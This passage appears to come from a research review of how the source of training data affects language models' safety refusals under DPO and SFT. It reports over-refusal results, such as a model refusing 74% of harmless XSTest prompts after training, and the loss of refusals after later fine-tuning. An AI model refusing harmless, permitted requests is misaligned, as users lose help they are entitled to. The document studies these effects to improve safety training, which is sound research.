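For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. If Llama's 74.4% refusal rate also held for its sampled responses, fewer than one pair in ten could have contained one refusal and one answer. In the other pairs, DPO trained the model to prefer one of two nearly identical texts. The resulting likelihood displacement moved probability away from the chosen refusals and towards compliance, as in the team's experiment with "No" and "Never".

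Several changes prevented the drop:

- The team kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar in the model's hidden embeddings. Refusal rates then rose. Keeping up to 15% worked too, but with more than that the rates fell again.
- Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
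- Pairs of responses that various other models had written and people had labelled caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals.

The filtered pairs still came entirely from the policy, so the policy's own responses are not harmful in themselves. The filter mostly removed pairs whose two responses were of the same type. Refusal rates fell when the team trained only on pairs with two refusals, and also when it trained only on pairs with two non-refusals. The success of the other models' responses also suggests that same-type pairs were the cause, since those responses gave the policy clearer contrasts to learn from.

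This also helps reconcile the experiment with Wang and colleagues' results, in which the policy's own samples did best. Their policies had been through SFT but no earlier preference training, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses. Both conditions make it more likely that a pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer. A finished chat model that refuses almost every time produces few such pairs, however many prompts a developer uses. The developer then has to sample more responses per prompt, discard pairs in which both responses are of the same type, or add a clearly unsafe response from another source.

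### Fine-tuning on the model's own refusals

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026) studied the source of safety data in supervised training, without preference pairs or DPO. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. To collect refusals, they added an instruction to refuse, let the model respond and kept only the responses that the WildGuard classifier labelled as refusals.

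A single attempt failed for 19.88% of the prompts, and repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.20%. The prompts that failed on the first attempt may be the ones on which the model most needs training, and a developer who drops them would not see the gap in the finished dataset.

SFT on the larger set taught the model to refuse. Its refusal rate on political test prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 2% before training. The model had written most of the training refusals itself, but it still learned to refuse too widely. These refusals were also not typical of its behaviour before training, when it rarely refused the political test prompts. It had produced them only under an instruction that was absent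 afterwards.

Adding harmless prompts with proper answers reduced the over-refusal. The model did not learn to imitate these answers. Instead, training penalized changes in its next-token distributions along each answer $y$:

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The source of the answers can matter even in this case. Along the model's own answer, the penalty preserves its behaviour in places that it often reaches, while another model's answer may lead through text that it would seldom write.

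The team compared about 5,000 answers from an external dataset with the model's own answers to almost exactly the same prompts. When the refusals came from single attempts, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with the external answers and 5.2% with the model's own. In a second dataset, which filled in missing refusals with ones from other prompts, the figures were 25.2% and 4.4%. In both cases, the model's own answers led to a modest rise in unsafe responses.

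WildGuard had also checked that the model's own answers were not refusals, but nobody had checked the external answers, so the two sets differed in both source and verification. A separate comparison suggests that verification matters less, because checking the model's own answers to another set of harmless prompts brought no significant further improvement. The 10-point difference in the single-attempt runs is also not much larger than the largest gap between two random seeds, which was 8 points, although the second dataset showed a larger effect in the same direction.

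The model was less safe on general harmful prompts when its over-refusal rate was low. At the end of a run with the model's own harmless answers, the over-refusal rate was 3%, but the unsafe rate was 20.6%, not far below the 26.26% before training. Refusals of political requests apparently carried over to other harmful requests only when the model refused almost indiscriminately. ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains a model on its own refusals of general harmful prompts, avoided this trade-off, with a reported over-refusal rate of 1.2% on XSTest and unsafe rates between 0.3% and 9.1% on the same three safety benchmarks.

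The choice of harmless prompts also had a strong effect. López-Ávila and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as factual questions about the same event or institution and had the model answer them. Adding these answers cut over-refusal on similar held-out questions from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the matching harmful requests fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. All these results concern political persuasion, and nearly all come from one model.

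### Stock refusals and later training

Developers often fine-tune a safe model on new tasks, and the model can then stop refusing harmful requests even if the new data are harmless. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals partly cause this. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful prompts, half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". The most common five-word opening in answers to harmless prompts appeared in only about 1% of them.

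A model may learn a fixed refusal as an isolated string, with little connection to the request. In a test with SFT, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed sentence unrelated to safety, and reproduced either one almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Responses that explained what was wrong with each request produced a much smaller initial gradient (7.3, compared with 58.6 for the fixed refusal), so they required less change from the model.

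The team then ran SFT on three base models, using 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with one of three kinds of response. To get the explained refusals, they asked the chat version of each base model to analyse why the request was harmful. For Llama and Qwen, they first had to weaken the chat model's tendency to give stock refusals. Next, they ran further SFT on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that led to a harmful answer before and after this further training.

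| Response to harmful prompts in SFT | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B-v0.1 (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 49.3, then 74.8 | 23.9, then 86.5 | 41.9, then 79.8 |
| Chat model's usual response | 46.5, then 63.8 | 18.3, then 73.2 | 37.7, then 68.7 |
| Explained refusal | 28.8, then 58.7 | 10.5, then 70.1 | 35.1, then 60.6 |

Explained refusals gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in every column, both before and after the further training. But even the best models gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts after that training. The Llama model refused harmless requests on XSTest about as often with explained refusals (9.6%) as with stock refusals (9.2%). The explained refusals are also longer and more varied than the stock ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and variety from the effect of how natural the text is for the model.

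Zhang and colleagues compared DPO on SafeRLHF pairs, which were generated by Alpaca-7B, with DPO on pairs of the policy's own samples. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt from each policy. One model scored each response for helpfulness ($r$) and another scored it for harm ($c$, negative for a safe response). The chosen response was the safe one with the lowest $r \times c$. For example, a helpful and clearly safe response with $r = 2$ and $c = -3$ scores $-6$, so it is preferred to an unhelpful refusal with $r = -1$ and $c = -5$, which is safer but scores $+5$. The rejected response was the most harmful of the 50, if any were harmful. This method avoids most of the pairs of near-identical refusals that caused problems for Razin and colleagues.

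| Policy | SafeRLHF pairs, after DPO (%) | Own samples, after DPO (%) | SafeRLHF pairs, after further SFT (%) | Own samples, after further SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

After further SFT, the policies trained on their own samples gave harmful answers slightly less often than those trained on SafeRLHF pairs, by 2 to 4 points. But only for Mistral did training on its own samples lead to a smaller increase in harmful answers during the further SFT. Alpaca's rate rose by 26 points after training on its own samples and by 20 after training on SafeRLHF pairs, and for Vicuna the two increases were about equal. Alpaca and Vicuna ended with lower rates when trained on their own samples because their rates were lower before the further SFT, so the DPO results give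 little support to the claim that training on own samples makes safety last longer.

The source of the responses also doesn't easily explain Alpaca's result. The policy is a reproduction of the model that wrote the SafeRLHF pairs, so those pairs were probably already close to its own distribution. Its improvement more likely came from choosing among 50 responses instead of two, and from the selection rule.

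A further test with Alpaca used the same 50 samples and the same definition of a safe response, changing only which safe response was chosen. The team ranked the responses by perplexity, which is $\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\log p(y \mid x)\big)$ for a response of $n$ tokens and is low for text to which the model assigns high probability. The absolute rates differ greatly from those in the main comparison, so only the contrasts within this test are useful.

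| Chosen response | Harmful answers after DPO (%) | Harmful answers after further SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8 | 58.6 |
| Random | 11.9 | 61.0 |
| Best combination of helpfulness and safety | 13.3 | 60.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9 | 65.8 |

The policy generated all of these responses, but safety lasted longest with the ones it was most likely to generate and shortest with the ones it was least likely to generate. Choosing a safe response at random gave the best results immediately after DPO, so a developer who tested the policy only then would have picked random selection instead.

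Relying on the policy's own samples also leaves some prompts without an acceptable response. In 50 attempts per prompt, Alpaca produced none for 34.4% of the prompts, and Mistral and Vicuna produced none for about 11.5% each. Zhang and colleagues skipped these prompts, so DPO never covered the requests that each policy handled worst. They suggest drawing more samples or using verified responses from other models. If the policy almost never responds safely to a prompt, a verified response from another model may be the only practical way to give it a safe example.
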